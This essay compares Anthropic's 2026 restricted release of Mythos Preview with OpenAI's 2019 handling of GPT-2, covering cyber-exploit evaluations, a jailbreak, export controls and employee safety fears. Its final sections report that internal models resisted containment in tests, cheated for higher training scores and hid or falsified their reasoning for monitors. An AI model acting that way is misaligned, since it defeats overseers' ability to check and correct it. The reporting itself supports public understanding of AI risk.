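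The Decoder saw a large difference in the evidence. OpenAI had published text samples and a list of imagined misuses, while Anthropic published specific flaws that other people could check. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had already fixed both flaws. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without telling attackers now.

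Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as one of the main reasons for limiting its release. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

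### What outside tests found

These were Anthropic's own figures, so outside tests matter more. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview puzzles in which an attacker must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

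The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Because there were only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

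Mythos Preview initially failed another simulation, this one of an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a later version solved it in three of ten attempts.

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal and that GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of the sceptics' comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others had used tests too easy for both models to show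 a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In April, 21 large organisations reported 2.4 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 level, and in May 3.6 times as many. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. But the partners had up to $100 million of free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

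The closest thing to a controlled comparison was a test on curl, a data-transfer program whose code people had already checked exceptionally thoroughly, reportedly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools. Anthropic had announced a leap in both finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in writing exploits, but that its improvement in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear.

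### A second false alarm?

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a model of the same class. The public version had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave a second version, Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

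The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, took this as proof of a trick, writing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "once again played the media like a fiddle". He reminded readers that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating their 2019 routine.

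Others thought the caution was justified. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic was probably right in this case. He found the security risks credible and considered giving trusted teams some extra time a reasonable trade-off.

Marcus's comparison is right about the people and the publicity but weaker about the danger, because a company that withholds a model until it has safeguards, then releases it with them, has done what it said it would. OpenAI, by contrast, eventually published the same GPT-2 it had withheld, without comparable safeguards.

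The 2026 delay could also achieve more because software makers could use the time to fix flaws, which had no equivalent in 2019. Each fix is a benefit even if the attack never comes. The number of flaws found is a rough measure of what the nine weeks achieved, though finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it.

Like OpenAI's forecast, Anthropic's was flawed because it gave no date or scale. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would spread before long and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Outsiders could test what Mythos Preview was able to do, and largely confirmed it for exploits, but they could not test the prediction about damage. Anthropic, Clark's own company, followed his lesson about experiments but not his lesson about timing and severity.

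### The June order

Three days after the public release, the US government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon reportedly led the White House to shut down*, reported that Amazon's chief executive had warned about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and noted that the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. But according to Fortune (2026), others said Anthropic had brought this on itself by arguing that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly.

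Clark warned in 2024 that departing from norms because of an imagined future provokes a reaction. In 2019 researchers reacted by copying GPT-2. In 2026 the reaction came partly from a government that took a company's description of its product seriously, though the reported trigger was a specific weakness, not the April announcement. The model was jailbroken three days after release, which weakens the claim that safeguards had made it fit for the public. The jailbreak doesn't support the view that the alarm was false either, because it would have mattered little if the abilities behind the safeguards had been harmless.

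According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. The models returned the next day. Nobody could have withdrawn and restored GPT-2 in this way, because its weights were on other people's computers. In this respect Anthropic's policy is closer to the GPT-3 service than to staged release. By October Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals, who had to qualify for models with fewer restrictions.

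### The fears of November

A new form of the old phrase appeared on 24 November 2026 in the title of Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones altogether.

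The employees in 2026 worried mainly about what the models themselves would do, whereas OpenAI worried in 2019 about what people would do with GPT-2. The sources told Mills that internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, that they learned to cheat for higher scores in training, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. None of the warnings about GPT-2 or GPT-3 concerned such behavior, so the record of spam and propaganda is poor evidence for or against the 2026 fears.

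Outsiders have less evidence to judge by than they had in 2019, when anyone could read GPT-2's samples and download its smallest version. The sources were anonymous and the models were private, though some evidence was public. An unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and Mills reported that unreleased models had been responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. The charge of hype is also less convincing than it was for GPT-2. A company may gain from announcing that its product is alarmingly powerful, but these claims came from employees who told a reporter they feared their executives would put profit before safety.

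OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had depended on the opposite assumption, and nobody had reason to think the full model could do harm while it stayed on the company's own computers.
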